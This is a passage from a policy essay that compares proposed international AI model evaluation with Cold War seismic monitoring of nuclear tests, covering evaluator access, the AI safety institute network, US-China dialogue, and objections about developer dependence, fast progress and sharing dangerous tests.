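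On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed his own company to doing this. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Because such evaluators would work on the premises of the organisation they were checking, they would be more like the inspectors in a dismantling plant than like seismologists at a foreign observatory. Their freedom to publish would matter as much as their access.

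Government institutes have already tried joint testing. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a Meta model with public weights on general academic knowledge, languages and the tendency to invent facts. The US government reported that even small differences in method could affect the results.

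The four data centres learned something similar in 1991, when only about 40 per cent of events appeared in all their lists. In a useful trial for AI, each institute would test the same model separately, and the institutes would then publish how far their results differed and why, rather than an average that hid the disagreement.

China was not among the network's founders. The Group had also started without the Soviet Union, which joined within a year. Chinese institutes might find it easier to join a trial if the invitation came from a country outside the American alliance system. Singapore and Kenya belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and Singapore has already helped to lead joint tests. Switzerland also has relevant expertise, since its two federal institutes of technology released their own language model, Apertus, in September 2025. But none of these countries controls the leading models,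 whereas Sweden could record other countries' explosions from its own territory.

Washington and Beijing are also talking directly. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November. An agreement to limit models would need a shared way of measuring them, which an incident channel does not. The two governments could attach a technical group to the dialogue, as the Geneva conference did with its group of seismologists. The group would at first have only two members, so other countries would have to rely on what those two chose to publish.

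If states kept the judgement, the group would report measurements and each government would decide whether a model was too dangerous. The group's members would still have to choose which abilities to test, and that choice could itself be political, because they would have no agreed idea of what a future treaty might forbid. In seismology, everyone knew what a test ban would prohibit, even during the years when nobody was negotiating one.

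### Three objections

The hardest objection to answer is that AI evaluators depend on the developers. A company could withhold its strongest model, limit the time for testing or withdraw an invitation. Seismologists also relied on data from the governments they were monitoring, but they could check large events with stations abroad, whereas no outside instrument can detect what an unreleased model can do.

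A group can begin with models that anyone can download, which it needs no permission to test, and use the results to decide what access it needs to other models. Companies could then pledge wider access. Their pledges would be much more useful if the evaluators chose their own tests, kept complete records and could publish without the company's approval. But companies can easily withdraw a voluntary pledge, so governments that wanted to rely on the measurements would probably have to require access by law.

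Another difficulty is that AI develops quickly. METR published its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, whereas the Group took eight years to reach its first global trial. AI models also soon become too capable for evaluators' tasks to measure, while a seismometer that could measure a test in 1976 could still measure one in 1996.

An AI group would therefore have to standardise its procedures and keep changing the tasks. The Group's basic 1978 design survived enormous changes in communications and computers in much the same way. The experts produced that design in less than two years, and governments caused most of the later delay.

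Changing the tasks would make it harder to compare a new model with an old one. Evaluators could keep a few downloadable models as fixed references and test them on each new set of tasks, much as seismologists use explosions of known yield to calibrate their estimates. They would also have to replace the references regularly, because the comparison would be impossible if every old model failed all the new tasks.

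Sharing the tests could also do harm. A detailed test of whether a model can plan an attack may be useful to an attacker, and rival states would learn from the results which abilities were achievable. If the questions leak, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would make the scores too high. Seismologists had less reason to worry about sharing their data, since earthquake records do not help anyone build a bomb.

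Institutes could reduce this risk by sharing their reporting rules and harmless tasks widely while keeping dangerous tasks to themselves. For the dangerous tasks, they might report only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold. This would be a kind of information barrier, and like the green light at the dismantling plant, it would give other governments a result they could not check for themselves. Joint trials on harmless tasks avoid this problem, but governments may learn little from them about dangerous abilities. The Group had a similar gap after its second trial, because it had not yet tried to use the shared data to tell explosions from earthquakes.
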